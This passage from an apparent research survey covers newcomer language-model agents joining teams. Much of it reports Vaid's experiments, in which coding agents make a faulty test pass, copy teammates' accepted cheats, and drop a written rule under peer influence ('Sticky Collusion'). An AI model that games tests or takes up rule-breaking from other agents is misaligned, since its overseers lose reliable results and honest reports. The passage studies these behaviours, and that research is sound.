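More capable models were not reliably better at this. Two fairly small models usually chose the safe option, while several larger ones did not. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, although the copies did not share a consistent code. Giving both players the same written principles of coordination led them to choose the safe 5 points. This requires the designers to agree on the principles beforehand, which ad hoc teamwork rules out. But a newcomer that joins a team midway has an advantage over these players, because it can watch which signals the team already uses.

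### Joining agents already at work

A more capable newcomer can make a team worse. *TeamTR* (2026) describes a team of three language models trained together. Replacing the smallest with a larger, newer model immediately lowered the team's score on mathematics problems by 18%, and the team recovered only gradually with more training. Adjusting the new model to the team on 500 examples beforehand largely prevented the drop. This adjustment resembles the practice a *RecBayes* agent gets with a known team, but here the whole team kept training after the replacement.

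Adding a second agent sometimes makes the result worse. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each add a feature to the same program, and their changes may conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of cases, a rate around 50% lower than that of a single agent that did both jobs. The replacement test would not detect this, because it compares a newcomer with another member in the same place, not with an empty place.

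A newcomer may also pick up its team's bad habits. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) paired a fresh agent with one that ignored a written rule. The fresh agent obeyed the rule at first, but tended to adopt its partner's practice when rewards favoured doing so.

### When the team's behaviour is a bad guide

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how cheating spreads among coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

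When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier code, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from the problems, since a problem that tempts an agent's teammates to cheat is likely to tempt the agent too. The controlled tests, in which Vaid planted the earlier code, are therefore better evidence. In those tests, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The 44% starting rate was high because the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

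Much of the work on identifying teams assumes that a team's actions show what a newcomer should help it do. Vaid's experiments bear on this assumption, though they did not test whether agents can identify a team. Suppose a newcomer thinks its team's task is equally likely to be writing correct code or passing the tests by any means. If teams with the first task cheat 7% of the time and teams with the second cheat 90% of the time, seeing the team cheat once makes the second task about 13 times as likely as the first. With that belief, the newcomer would predict the team's next moves well but would help with something the instructions forbid.

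The agents may not have reasoned this way. A teammate's code also shows how to cheat, and an agent might copy it without concluding anything about the task. There is some evidence for both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%, so approval made a difference. But in another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

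Warning agents about the problem helped less when the team's earlier cheating had been marked as accepted. After a teammate named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted. So even when a newcomer can read the rules and a teammate answers honestly, it may give more weight to what its team has previously done without penalty.

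The effect of seeing an accepted cheat did not always carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often a working team would start to cheat.

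A designer could have a newcomer predict its teammates' next moves from their behaviour but take its goal from the instructions. Vaid's agents already had the instructions, so the newcomer would also need training or checks that keep it following the instructions when its teammates do something else.
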